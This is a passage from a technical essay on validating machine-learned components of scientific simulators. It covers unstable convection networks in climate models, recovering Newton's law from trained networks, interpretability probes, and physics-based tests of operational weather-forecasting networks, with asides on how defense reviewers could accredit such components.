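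Brenowitz and Bretherton then retrained the network without inputs for humidity above roughly 6 km or temperature above roughly 11 km. The new version ran for up to 100 days without crashing. Over ten-day forecasts, its errors in heat and water were about half those of the coarse model without any convection scheme. That model was a weak baseline and crashed after nine days, but it was the only one they could easily use.

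The fix, which they describe as a "rather crude human intervention", did not correct everything. The main tropical circulation soon fell to half its proper strength, and by about day 10 tropical rainfall minus evaporation was 40% too low. The network tended to predict light rain all over the tropics instead of heavy rain in some places and none in others.

### Predicting the crash with a simple wave model

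The response function describes one column on its own. A crash also depends on how the surrounding air reacts, so Brenowitz, Beucler and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting and Stabilizing Machine-Learning Parametrizations of Convection*, connected it to a simplified model of waves in the atmosphere. For small departures from average conditions, the model is

∂q/∂t = −(dq̄/dz)·w + Q₂

∂s/∂t = −(ds̄/dz)·w + Q₁

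∂w/∂t = buoyancy − w/(5 days),

where q is humidity, s is a measure of heat, w is the speed of rising air, z is height, and bars mark averages. In the first two equations, rising air brings up air with a different humidity and heat content, and the network adds its own effect. In the third, warm air rises and friction slows it.

The response function replaces Q₁ and Q₂ with weighted sums of q and s at all levels. For a wave of a given length, the equations then reduce to one matrix equation, dX/dt = T·X, where X lists q, s and w at every level. Its solutions change over time as e^(λt), where λ is an eigenvalue of T. The real part of λ is the wave's growth rate, and the imaginary part gives its speed. Finding both takes far less computation than running the full simulator.

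With all inputs present, the model contained many growing waves. One was 6,283 km long, moved at 44 meters per second and grew at a rate of 1.29 per day, which means that it doubled about every 13 hours. Its vertical structure resembled no known form of tropical weather. Brenowitz and colleagues then removed the upper inputs separately, by setting the matching entries of the response function to zero:

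| Upper-level inputs removed | Speed of the fastest growing wave | Full simulation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 m/s | Crashed |
| Temperature only | 50 m/s | No result given |
| Humidity only | 100 m/s | No result given |
| Both | 1 m/s | Ran stably |

The response function had suggested that humidity was the cause, but according to the wave model, removing humidity alone would not have prevented the crash. Growing waves seem to cause a crash only if they move faster than about 5 meters per second. The repaired network still had slower growing waves, including a stationary one that resembled the clustering of moist air in more detailed simulations.

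The method was less successful at explaining a second network, which another team had trained on a climate model with small storm simulations embedded in each column. This network crashed every simulation within 15 days. Removing its upper inputs did not help, and simulations still crashed after about three days. The wave model did show that the network was unstable, and suggested that feeding in many slightly altered copies of the inputs and averaging the predictions would stabilize it once the alterations reached about 16%. In full simulations, no run with alterations of 15% or less lasted more than 21 days, while runs with 20% lasted longer. Brenowitz and colleagues could predict and delay the failure, but they found no wrong assumption to remove. They suspect that the network fitted its data imperfectly.

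The wave model also gave a false alarm before the response function was smoothed in a similar way. It predicted growing waves with speeds over 300 meters per second for a related network that had run stably for years of simulated time. An accrediting official could reasonably investigate after a bad result from such a test, but should not treat a good result as proof of safety.

### Conceptual model validation after training

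This work counts as conceptual model validation because the researchers judged an assumption on its physical merits. They recovered an unwritten assumption that humid air at 12 km brings on rain below, and compared it with the theory of convection. They rejected it despite the strong correlation in the data, and changed the structure of the model. Sargent asks reviewers to make this kind of check, but here it happened after training and covered one assumption out of an unknown number. The repaired network's response to humidity at around 500 millibars still oscillated strongly from level to level, and Brenowitz and Bretherton did not explain why.

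The error was easier to find because the network had only 70 inputs, nearly all arranged by height. An expert could view its whole response to heat and water in four charts and see at once that the influence ran in the wrong direction. With thousands of inputs in no natural order, the same table of derivatives would be much harder to read. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026) warn in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* that standard explanation methods struggle when inputs are highly correlated or the system changes over time. Convection has both properties, so the researchers had to build a method around the physics of their problem.

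They also needed theory, in this case Kuang's results and a general understanding that storms grow upward, to interpret a drying of 10 grams per kilogram per day.

Finally, the failure was obvious because the simulation crashed. Brenowitz and colleagues also ran the sort of check an expert might try first, testing how the networks responded to the two best-known controls on convection: moisture in the lower and middle atmosphere, and the stability of the air. Rain increased in moist, unstable air, as it should. The crash exposed the networks' dependence on the air above, which this check had missed. If a learned radar component had an equally bad assumption, the simulated battle would probably run to the end without crashing, possibly with the wrong winner.

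A record of the training data would have helped only a little. It would have included the three-hour interval, and a reviewer who already knew how briefly water stays at 12 km might have become suspicious. Brenowitz and Bretherton think more frequent data might have reduced the problem, but they reached that view after tracing the fault.

### Trusting a component that represents no process

Philosophers disagree about how much this can achieve. Kawamleh argues that replacing a conventional scheme with a network makes predictions less reliable because the network does not represent convection, even indirectly. On this view, scientists therefore cannot test or improve how the network represents the process. They can only check how well its outputs fit, and a good fit may mean that the network has reproduced its training data without learning anything general.

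Kawamleh's main evidence comes from a neural network that Rasp, Pritchard and Gentine trained in 2018. The climate model containing it ran stably when the sea surface was up to 3°C warmer than in training. At 4°C, the band of heavy tropical rain became indistinct and unrealistic patterns developed. Kawamleh lists three other studies in which learned components also failed to generalize.

These results are a good reason to distrust such networks in a warmer climate, but they do not establish why the networks fail. The training data contained nothing as warm as the failed test, and a conventional scheme with constants tuned to today's weather can also fail in a warmer climate. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Crowdsourcing the Frontier*, point to later work in which it proved useful to train networks on several climates or to transform the inputs so that they vary less between climates. But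 the second approach partly supports Kawamleh, because someone has to know enough physics to choose or check the transformation.

Kawamleh's claim that only tests of fit remain is less convincing, because Brenowitz and Bretherton had already compared a network's learned relation with theory, which is not a test of fit. Other researchers have built some of the process into a network's outputs. The network in *Use of neural networks for stable, accurate and physically consistent parameterization* (2020) predicts the effects of different processes separately. Where possible, it predicts the flow between layers instead of the net change in each. This, together with the way it calculates rainfall, makes it conserve energy exactly. It is therefore too strong to say that the network "represents no process", although an engineer still could not read how it relates humidity to each flow.

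Knüsel and Baumberger defend a more moderate position in *Understanding climate phenomena with data-driven models* (2020). They ask whether a model helps people understand the climate. The answer depends on how accurately and deeply the model represents the climate and how well people can grasp the model. A learned model can provide this understanding if scientists can argue from its agreement with background knowledge that it represents the phenomenon accurately, and if they can simplify it enough to follow. The repaired convection network partly meets both conditions, since its response broadly agrees with Kuang's and fits on one page.

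In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan argues that the main obstacle to understanding is weak evidence connecting a model to what it models, not the model's opacity. Sullivan calls this weakness link uncertainty. Three equally opaque networks illustrate the argument. One identifies skin cancer from photographs. It can add to doctors' understanding because they already know a great deal about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer. Another predicts diseases from medical records, where the connection is less certain. A third guesses sexual orientation from faces, but it reveals little about the origins of orientation because it partly picks up grooming and photographic habits.

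The skin cancer example shows where this argument needs more support. The earlier case of the surgeons' ink marks showed that a network can use something other than the mole, however much doctors know about moles. Similarly, there is excellent evidence that humid air favors rain, but this network relied on humidity at the wrong height. In a later paper, Sullivan adds that the higher-level features a model relies on matter more than its inner details. That fits the convection case well, since nobody had to interpret the weights. But researchers did have to look beyond the network's accuracy to find out which features it used.

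Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, replies that learned models have a solid empirical basis and that the uncertainty concerns the causal mechanisms behind the patterns they find. This seems to explain the convection network's error better. The link between high humidity and rain was real and very strong, but the network used it in the wrong causal direction. A forecaster could have safely used the link just to tell whether it was raining, but it became dangerous inside a simulator, where the network's predictions change its future inputs.

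### Learned climate components in 2025 and 2026

Stable simulations are now much easier to achieve. Lin and colleagues followed up a 2024 competition in which about 700 teams predicted the output of small storm simulations embedded in a climate model. They trained 90 networks, covering six designs and five training setups with three random seeds for each combination, and connected each one to the climate model. Most ran stably for four or five simulated years, although on a very coarse grid of 384 columns.

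The failures that remain are hard to predict from offline scores. Networks that differed only in random seed scored almost the same offline, but in one setup, one of the three crashed in the fourth year while the others kept running. Extra inputs, such as latitude and recent changes in the column, improved every design offline. In the coupled model, the same inputs made one design crash within ten days. Another design had drifted badly without them, but with them it had the lowest temperature errors of all.

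Lin and colleagues ask whether the designs that crashed had learned unphysical links between distant levels of the atmosphere, which would be much the same fault as in 2019, but they leave the question to future research. They also found nearly identical errors across all six designs, including too little water vapor in the tropics, so here too agreement between networks did not mean they were right.

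Researchers still remove suspicious inputs by hand. *Machine Learning of Vertical Fluxes by Unresolved Midlatitude Mesoscale Processes* (2026) leaves the speed of rising air out of the network's inputs to reduce false sensitivities, and checks whether the network's response tends to damp a small disturbance. According to the paper, this check is not a formal test of stability, which would require a coupled simulation or an analysis like that of Brenowitz and colleagues.

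Coupled tests also have to run long enough. In *From stable online coupling to decade-long climate simulations* (2026), an early network for cloud processes in the German climate model ICON ran for about 1.3 simulated years before it crashed, so it would have passed a one-year test. Errors had built up gradually, with the tropics too warm and the high latitudes too cold. With more training data, later versions ran stably for up to a decade.

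Weather forecasting is less demanding than climate simulation because each run covers only days. *Machine learning based radiative parameterization scheme and its performance* (2026) describes a network that imitates the radiation code in a Chinese forecasting model and was tested in 50 ten-day forecasts. Although its developers could compare it with the original code at any time, they still had to solve a stability problem before considering it for routine use.

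For defense, the most useful idea may be to rely more on a conventional scheme when the network is likely to be wrong. In *Beyond the Training Data*, Heuer, Beucler and colleagues (2025) trained a convection network to predict its own error as well as the effects of storms. When the predicted error is high, ICON gives more weight to its conventional convection scheme, whose assumptions scientists can read. They also added noise to the inputs during training, and ICON then ran stably for 20 simulated years, both with the two schemes mixed and with the network alone. A radar simulator could use the fourth-root law in the same way, giving an analyst who entered a small drone a reasonable estimate as well as a warning.

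This arrangement depends on the network identifying when its own predictions are unreliable, which it learns to do from the same training data. Heuer and colleagues accept that a separate detector for unfamiliar conditions might be more reliable. The 2019 network predicted heating and drying poorly near 12 km, so an estimate of its own error might have flagged those levels, but it would not have shown that the network was treating humid air there as a cause of the rain below.

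## Looking for the law of gravity in trained networks

The climate researchers could tell that their network reacted wrongly to humid air, but they had no complete theory of convection to compare the whole network with. Planetary motion has such a theory. Newton's law gives the gravitational force between two bodies as

F = G·m₁·m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If someone trains a network on orbits and claims to have recovered a conceptual model from it, anyone can check the claim against this formula. Two research groups tried this and got opposite results. Much of the difference probably comes from how much physics they wrote down before training.

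### Recovering the law from 30 years of orbits

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, took NASA's records of 31 bodies: the Sun, the planets and the larger moons. They trained on 30 years of positions at half-hour intervals and kept three more years for validation. Their model was a graph network, which treats each body as a point, connects every pair of points, and uses one small neural network to work out the effect along each connection. It calculates motion as follows:

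1. For each pair of bodies, the small network takes the displacement between them and one adjustable number for each body, and returns a vector.
2. The model applies this vector to one body and its exact opposite to the other.
3. It adds up all the vectors acting on each body.
4. It divides the sum by that body's adjustable number to get the body's acceleration.

Training adjusted the small network and the numbers together until the accelerations matched the records to within about 0.2%. The vectors therefore serve as forces and the numbers as masses.

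The researchers then used symbolic regression, a computer search for short formulas that fit a set of values. They gave the program 500 examples of the small network's inputs and outputs, and it built formulas by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing the inputs. It tried over a hundred million formulas and scored each by how much accuracy it gained for its extra complexity. The formula with the best score had the form of Newton's law.

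The masses were less accurate at first, with an average error of 9.1%. When the researchers replaced the small network with the formula and fitted the masses again, the error fell to 1.6%. The worst estimates were for bodies that hardly pull on anything else, such as Neptune's moon Nereid. A body's mass cancels out of its own acceleration, so the data contain very little information about the mass of such a body. As in the epidemic example, the equations show which quantities the data cannot determine.

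Much of the theory was in place before training began:

| Part of the theory | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Bodies act on each other in pairs, and the forces add up | Written into the network |
| The forces between two bodies are equal and opposite | Written into the network |
| Acceleration is force divided by a fixed number for each body | Written into the network |
| Only relative positions matter | Written into the network |
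| No direction in space is special | Encouraged by rotating the data at random |
| The masses | Learned |
| How force depends on the masses and the distance | Learned, then turned into a formula |

Lemos and colleagues acknowledge that they could not have found the law without these assumptions. Logarithmic units for distance and force also helped. A reviewer could have read and disputed most of this conceptual model before training. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that interpretability can supply a conceptual model where none exists. It is much better evidence for a mixed approach, in which engineers write down what they know, leave one relation open, and recover that relation from the trained network.

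The approach goes back to *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* (2019), which deliberately matched the parts of a graph network to forces and their sum. According to the review *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025), the approach has also worked on a problem with no known answer, producing a new formula that predicts the concentration of dark matter from the mass of nearby cosmic structures.

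### A transformer that predicted orbits without the law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, built in almost none of this. They used a transformer with 109 million parameters, the type of network behind large language models, which predicts the next item in a sequence. They simulated 10 million solar systems, divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins so that the network could handle positions like words, and trained it to predict where each body would be next.

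The network's predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position. When predicting one step ahead, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of assuming the planet had not moved. The network would pass almost any output validation for predicting orbits of this kind.

To find out whether the network had learned Newtonian mechanics, the researchers devised an inductive bias probe. The idea is that when a network has to generalize from a few examples, its guesses reveal which cases it treats as alike. The probe works like this:

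1. The tester chooses a theory and lists the quantities that matter in it, called the state. In Newton's theory these are the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. The tester invents 100 small tasks, each with 100 examples whose answers depend only on the state.
3. A separate copy of the network gets a little further training, called fine-tuning, on each task.
4. All 100 copies answer the same new questions, and the tester measures how similar their answers are for different pairs of inputs.
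5. The tester does the same with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state, and compares the two.

If two planets have nearly the same masses, positions and velocities, the oracle's outputs for them are nearly the same in every task. The same should be true of a network that bases its outputs on Newton's state. The transformer's outputs, however, often differed for orbits in very similar states and were often similar for orbits in very different states.

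Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the transformer to predict the size of the gravitational force, then ran symbolic regression on its predictions. They repeated the search on five random samples of 1,000 points and got five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which does not contain the distance. Symbolic regression on the predictions of a simple model that received the true state produced Newton's law all five times.

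All five formulas came from the same fine-tuned network, so they are not evidence that retraining changes what a network learns. The cosines are also weak evidence of what the network computes, because the search could use sines and cosines and had to return a formula even when no short one fit. The safer conclusion is that no simple law describes this network's force predictions.

An experiment with the board game Othello suggests what such networks learn instead. Researchers fine-tuned a network that had learned to predict legal moves so that it would reconstruct the board. It often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the right one. The network had apparently kept little more than it needed to predict the next move. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and Ahn, 2025) similarly argues that predicting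 the next item gives a transformer no inherent reason to compress the past into a compact state with consistent rules, and adds a training objective that provides one.

For a simulator, the probe matters most if a program plans to adapt one trained network to several jobs. A component that only predicts orbits is never fine-tuned, so failing the probe does not prove that its predictions will be wrong. But the result means a reviewer cannot conclude from accurate orbit predictions, even at 99.99% accuracy, that the network has learned the correct law.

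### Which training choices matter

Three papers from 2026 respond to this result. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to the way the transformer received its data. When coordinates are converted into bins, the network starts with no information about which bins are close together and has to learn this from scratch. In the transformer that Vafa and colleagues released, the best linear readout of a bin's position from its internal code explained only about 86% of the variation. In that readout, a circular orbit looked more like a fuzzy cloud, which is a poor basis for calculating distances.

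Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead, and added noise to the inputs during training so that small errors would not build up. The network predicted well but still relied mainly on the shape of the orbit. What changed this was limiting how far back it could look:

| Past positions available | Variation in force explained | Variation in ellipse shape explained | Long-range prediction |
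|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | about 90% | Less accurate |
| 100 | about 90% | 99.8% | More accurate |

A standard approximation shows why two positions push a network toward forces:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)².

A network given only two positions has to compute the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. Given 100 positions, it can instead fit an ellipse and continue the curve, as Johannes Kepler did before Newton.

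An ellipse is a good conceptual model of a lone planet circling a star, but a bad one for a satellite that fires its engine. A developer who chose between the two networks by testing them on ordinary orbits would still pick the one that fits ellipses, because it is less sensitive to noise and predicts better. Liu and colleagues speculate that only the force-based network could handle truly unfamiliar cases. Their test was also easy, since every planet circled the same fixed star and the network never had to learn how force depends on the star's mass.

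Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, object to probing a network by fine-tuning it, because fine-tuning changes the network. They repeated the orbit experiment without changing the trained transformer, and fitted a linear readout of the force to one of its inner layers. On new systems, the readout's correlation with the true force was 0.91. After they fine-tuned the network as Vafa and colleagues had, the correlation was 0.05. The stars in the fine-tuning data all had the same mass, and the fine-tuned network had lost some of its information about speed and distance.

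Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. In a simulation of a supernova, the original network predicted poorly, and a readout of internal energy was off by 140% on average. Fine-tuning the whole network cut the average error to 18%. The network had learned the new task from the fine-tuning data, so the low error is weak evidence of what it had learned before.

These are strong reasons not to rely on fine-tuning alone. But Internò and colleagues overstate their result when they claim to have recovered Newton's law. Their best formula contains a 1/r² term, but it does not multiply that term by the two masses, and it adds a leftover expression built from sines. The correlation fell to about 0.4 for Venus, and the size of the force was off by about 70% for Uranus. A correlation of 0.91 also means the readout explains at most 83% of the variation, below the 90% that Liu and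 colleagues regard as only a partial success. The two groups probably disagree less than their titles suggest, since both found that a transformer with a long memory contains rough information about force.

In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) kept the bins and the long memory and added physics to the training. In one version, the network also had to predict angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. Over three random seeds, the average squared error of its forecasts fell from 1.08 to 0.14 square astronomical units (one astronomical unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun). But the ordinary networks varied so much from seed to seed that this average is unreliable. In a later comparison with five seeds, both versions received the velocities and masses as inputs. The error was 0.23 without angular momentum and 0.14 with it, and the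 version with angular momentum had the lower error in three of the five seeds.

Another version received the distances and relative motions between bodies. Its forecast error fell from 0.20 to 0.06, but its angular momentum drifted more, so a network can predict orbits better while obeying a conservation law less well. The researchers also gave the networks a small number of force labels and scored the predicted directions, with 1 being perfect. The best version averaged 0.54 and the plain transformer 0.34, but this result comes from a single pretraining seed.

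Training choices affect whether a transformer represents forces. So far, only the simplest setting has given a nearly exact result. The researchers, who like Lemos and colleagues already knew the law they were looking for, got that result by choosing a memory length that suits Newton's equations.

### Is the explanation faithful to the network?

If a developer gives reviewers a formula recovered from a network as the conceptual model, the formula must describe what the network computes, cover everything the simulator will use the network for, and still hold after retraining.

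Even the successful gravity experiment does not quite meet the first condition. The formula that Lemos and colleagues found predicted the planets' paths more accurately than the network it came from, whose orbits began to deviate after several months. This helps if the program discards the network and runs the formula, because reviewers then have an ordinary equation to validate. But it would be a serious mistake to keep running the network and document the formula as its conceptual model, because the two make different predictions.

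The radar example shows how far apart the two can be. The network there had learned a logarithmic curve instead of the fourth-root law. Suppose an analyst runs symbolic regression on the network's outputs between 1 and 10 square meters and allows powers but not logarithms. A formula close to

R = 103·σ^(1/4)

fits the network to within about 3%. It has the right exponent, and a radar engineer would approve it immediately. For a drone of 0.1 square meters it gives 58 km, but the network gives 22 km. The reviewers would have validated a law that the network never learned.

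Reviewers can catch this error easily and without trial data, because they can run the network on any input. They should compare the network's output with the explanation's predictions far outside the region where the analyst fitted the explanation. Here, one run at 0.1 square meters would be enough.

The readouts of force described above show only that a network contains information about the force. Showing that the network uses this information is harder. Vafa and colleagues point out that several different accounts of the state may be readable from the same network, and that a readout cannot show which one the network uses.

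Intervening in the network is a better test. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, looks for a small set of directions in a network's internal activity that a task depends on. The directions are necessary if removing them reduces performance to chance, and sufficient if performance survives when everything else is removed. In six language models, from GPT-2 Small to a version of Qwen with 32 billion parameters, a single direction controlled whether a verb was singular or plural, and reversing it made the models choose the wrong form. The equivalent test for the orbit transformers would be to alter the encoded force and check whether the planet's predicted path changes accordingly.

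Engineers who study simulators face another version of this problem when they apply explanation methods to a surrogate, a fast imitation of a slow simulation. Saves, Palar and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems*, warn that many of these methods do not distinguish effects in the simulation from those the surrogate added. If the simulation contains random variation, an analyst may end up explaining noise.

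### Does it cover the intended use?

A faithful explanation may still describe only part of what a network does. Vafa and colleagues cite two studies in which networks trained on Othello or arithmetic relied on a "bag of heuristics", a collection of rules that each work in some cases. A complete explanation of such a network might be a list too long for anyone to review, and any short formula would leave something out.

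Common summary methods also leave things out. A partial dependence plot shows how a prediction changes with one input, averaged over all the others. A radar network's predicted range might rise with altitude for large aircraft and fall by the same amount for small ones. If the two kinds are equally common, the plot for altitude is flat, and a reviewer would conclude that altitude doesn't matter. Palar and colleagues recommend combining overall summaries with explanations of individual predictions, for example at critical failures. That would reveal the problem if someone picked the right cases.

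People also tend to find only what they look for. Liu and colleagues could search for forces and ellipses because physicists know that both matter, and they acknowledge that their method requires this knowledge in advance. They also acknowledge that a network that encodes a force still does not output an equation. If a radar network relied on a regularity that no engineer had thought of, a search for known physics would miss it, and so would a data record.

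Developers can avoid some of this by designing the network so that all of it can be translated. *Weights to Code* (2026) turns a transformer restricted to discrete operations into a short computer program. This works for simple tasks such as adding the last two numbers in a sequence, and the examples include a gravity task. The gravity program copies values from nine and ten steps earlier and uses fitted constants such as −0.40 and −3.05. An engineer can read every line but would still have to work out what these steps have to do with gravity, so an expert cannot always judge a model from a complete description of it.

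For ordinary transformers, the theory is at an early stage. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems* (2025) describes their role in modeling systems that change over time as poorly understood, and it studies single-layer networks, while the orbit transformer has 12 layers. Interpretability attracts wide interest, and Palar and colleagues counted 8,097 publications in 2025 that mention both machine learning and "interpretable". But they found that general surveys of explanation methods mostly concern standard machine-learning tasks and pay little attention to the demands of simulation.

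### Would it survive retraining?

If every retrained network needed a new explanation, reviewers would have to start again whenever a program refined its simulation with new test data.

Schiffman offers the most encouraging evidence. Three small transformers learned the same four-state random process from different seeds, and their weights had almost nothing in common. But in each network the task depended on three directions out of 64, and the activity along those directions matched across networks with an average correlation of about 0.99. The dynamics along those directions also matched the true process. An explanation based on the shared process therefore held for all three networks, whereas one based on individual weights would not have carried over from one network to the next.

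The details were less stable in networks that learned to add numbers on a clock face with 53 hours. All of them solved the problem by rotation, but they used different sets of rotations. With further training on the same task, the number of directions involved grew from about 15 to 50 because the network stored the same calculation many times. An analyst who had identified the important directions early could remove them later and find that the network still worked.

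These were small networks with simple tasks. The verb experiment shows that something similar can happen in large models, but grammatical number is a single distinction between singular and plural, while a simulator component may combine dozens of physical effects.

In engineering, Saves and colleagues criticize the usual practice of choosing a surrogate by accuracy alone, because this ignores underspecification. They propose comparing the explanations of several surrogates and treating disagreement as a reason not to trust them yet. A defense program could do this with little effort by training ten radar networks and checking whether range depends on cross-section in the same way in all ten, though agreement would not prove that the relation is right.

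## Testing weather networks against known physics

Weather agencies use forecasting networks every day without a written account of the physics in them. Researchers mostly check whether such a network behaves like the atmosphere by testing its outputs rather than examining its weights. They set up a situation in which theory already gives the answer, run the network, and compare its output with that answer. A defense program could do the same with a learned component that nobody can interpret.

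### Networks in daily service

Instead of solving physical equations, a learned weather model applies a network N over and over:

x(t + Δt) = N(x(t)),

where x is the state of the whole atmosphere and Δt is usually between 6 and 24 hours. Most of these networks learned from ERA5, a reconstruction of about 40 years of past weather. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produced ERA5 by combining observations with its physics-based model.

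ECMWF began running its own network, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), four times a day in a public trial in October 2023. AIFS became operational on 25 February 2025, according to *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025). On 1 July 2025, ECMWF added a version that makes 51 slightly different forecasts at a time to show the range of possible weather (ECMWF, 2025). It upgraded AIFS again on 12 May 2026, together with its physics-based system, the IFS (ECMWF, 2026). At the same time, it stopped running experimental networks from outside developers, such as Aurora and GraphCast. In the United States, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration has released its own AI forecasting models, according to FERS's *Data driven climate modelling*.

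The main argument for these networks is their accuracy. Lang and Magnusson, in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, describe networks whose single forecasts match or beat those of physics-based models. The available written account is ECMWF's model card, *AIFS ENS 2.0*, which covers data, training, evaluation and known limitations. It resembles the cards that the US Department of Defense requires for AI in weapons. Meteorologists can learn from ECMWF's card how the network was built and scored, but it contains no equations for them to dispute.

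### Four experiments with known answers

Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, tested Pangu-Weather, a network from the Chinese company Huawei. They started from the average atmosphere for a season, which is smoother than any single day in the training data, and held it still by subtracting the network's own drift:

next state = N(current state) − [N(average) − average] + added heating.

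This formula returns the average atmosphere unchanged unless the experimenters add a disturbance, so any change is the network's response to what they added. They expected a local disturbance to affect the whole simulated globe at once, since nothing in the training prevented that. In a real atmosphere, waves and winds have to carry the effect outward.

In one experiment, researchers warmed the simulated air over part of the tropics by 0.1°C per day. After five days, the response was small and remained near the heating. By day 20, waves had spread into both hemispheres and were stronger in the winter hemisphere. Near the heating, the winds formed a pattern that Matsuno (1966) and Gill (1980) had derived from simplified equations.

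A harder experiment began with air that was out of balance. Away from the equator, large-scale winds blow roughly along lines of equal pressure, because the Earth's rotation turns air that would otherwise flow straight toward low pressure. Meteorologists call this geostrophic balance, and it fixes the wind speed:

V = (g/f) × slope of the pressure surface,

where g is gravity and f depends on latitude. At 45° north, a surface that drops 100 meters over 1,000 km gives a wind of about 9.5 meters per second. Hakim and Masanam lowered one pressure surface by 100 meters at 40° north and left the wind and temperature alone. After one hour, air was flowing into the low at about 5 meters per second. After three hours the wind had doubled and turned clockwise, and after six it blew nearly along the lines of equal pressure. Theory predicts a quarter turn in about nine hours at that latitude, so the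 timing was reasonable. Huawei had trained separate networks for steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours, which means that three different networks produced this sequence.

The remaining experiments concerned storms. A disturbance over the western North Pacific grew into realistic cyclones, which were much weaker under summer conditions. In the tropical Atlantic, areas of low pressure became hurricanes only if their pressure started more than about 5 hectopascals (hPa, the same as millibars) below that of their surroundings. When the researchers removed all the water vapor from a storm that had intensified quickly, it died out, as it should, because condensing vapor provides a hurricane's energy.

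These results are hard to explain if the network only recalls past weather maps. But Hakim and Masanam judged success by eye and did not run the same cases in a physics-based model. They describe the agreement as qualitative, "if not quantitative". They also did not set an acceptable error before testing, which Sargent's standard requires, so their tests were closer to face validation than to meeting that standard.

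### The same network fails on amounts

In *On some limitations of current data-driven weather forecasting models*, Bonavita (2023) of ECMWF measured similar physical properties in Pangu-Weather's ordinary forecasts. The forecasts looked much like ECMWF's own on a typical weather map, but differed in quantities that forecasters calculate from the wind.

Air rises where winds converge near the ground, and rising air makes rain. Bonavita found that the converging and diverging part of the wind was too weak compared with the rotating part, and weakened further as the forecast went on. The calculated vertical motion was about 40% weaker than in physics-based forecasts on the same grid. These figures came from only a few days in September 2023, but the physics-based forecasts for the same days stayed close to ERA5. In forecasts of Typhoon Doksuri more than five days ahead, Pangu-Weather gave a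 central pressure of 986 hPa and ECMWF's model gave 957 hPa, compared with an actual pressure of 944 hPa.

Training on average error explains part of this. Suppose air will rise at 2 units in one of two equally likely places and stay still in the other. A forecast that picks one place has a total squared error of 0 if right and 8 if wrong, or 4 on average. A forecast of 1 unit in both places always has a total squared error of 2, so it scores better even though it describes weather that cannot happen. Pangu-Weather's training used absolute error, which favors such in-between forecasts less strongly. Bonavita also found that Pangu-Weather's forecasts did not behave exactly like an average of possible outcomes, so the training error is probably not the whole explanation.

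Real air departs from geostrophic balance where it is rising, and Pangu-Weather's winds were, if anything, too close to balance. By contrast, *Assessing the ability of a stretched-grid deep-learning weather prediction model* (2026) found that a regional network's winds during storm Poly departed from balance far too much, and that smoothing the output brought them closer. An earlier case study of Storm Ciarán, *Do AI models produce better weather forecasts than physics-based models?* (2023), likewise found noisy pressure fields in several networks, along with peak winds that were too weak. A developer could therefore smooth forecasts to pass a balance test, at the risk of weakening the peak winds further, so reviewers need to measure both balance and peak wind speed.

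Developers can also address the fault during training. *Learning more physically realistic dynamics in machine-learning based weather forecasting* (2025) describes a training constraint that makes errors in different variables consistent with each other. Forecasts from the network trained this way kept a steadier geostrophic balance than those from a comparison network.

Newer networks avoid blurring by producing many sharp forecasts instead of one that averages the possible outcomes. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) tests four of them, including the first operational version of the AIFS ensemble. Unlike Pangu-Weather, the three purely learned networks had realistic amounts of energy in large and small weather systems. In the atmosphere, however, energy also passes from smaller systems to larger ones, and these networks did not reproduce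 that transfer as expected. A reviewer who checked only the amounts of energy would have passed all three. NeuralGCM, a hybrid that solves the equations for large-scale flow and uses a network for the rest, did reproduce the transfer but had too little energy in medium-sized systems. The evidence comes from one starting date, and Chen and colleagues inferred the transfer from changes in energy at each scale.

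### The growth of tiny errors

Theory and detailed simulations both indicate that a tiny error in the starting state of the atmosphere grows very rapidly in thunderstorms, then spreads to affect weather everywhere after about two weeks. This butterfly effect limits how far ahead anyone can forecast, however good the observations are.

Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, tested six networks for it after Pangu-Weather had failed their pilot study in 2023. They ran each network five times from almost identical states, which differed by a thousandth of the usual uncertainty in a forecast's starting point. For comparison they used ICON, a physics-based model. In its most detailed version, the energy of the differences grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours. They then looked for six signs of the butterfly effect:

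| Sign | ICON | Networks without numerical noise | Networks with numerical noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very fast growth at first | Yes | No | Yes, to varying degrees |
| Growth where it rains | Yes | No | No |
| A pattern unlike ordinary forecast uncertainty | Yes | No | Varies |
| Growth that starts at small scales | Yes | No | Partly |
| Growth mainly through diverging winds | Yes | No | No |
| A limit to forecasting | 12 to 13 days | None | About 15 to 17 days in the clearest cases |

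In Selz and Craig's tests, GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, came closest to ICON in how fast its errors grew, and it might have passed if they had measured only that. But its errors appeared evenly across the map instead of where it was raining, because they came from numerical noise, probably rounding errors on graphics processors. Two other networks, FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, lost their fast error growth completely when run on ordinary processors. A network can evidently give the expected answer for reasons unrelated to physics, so a test also needs to check how the answer arises.

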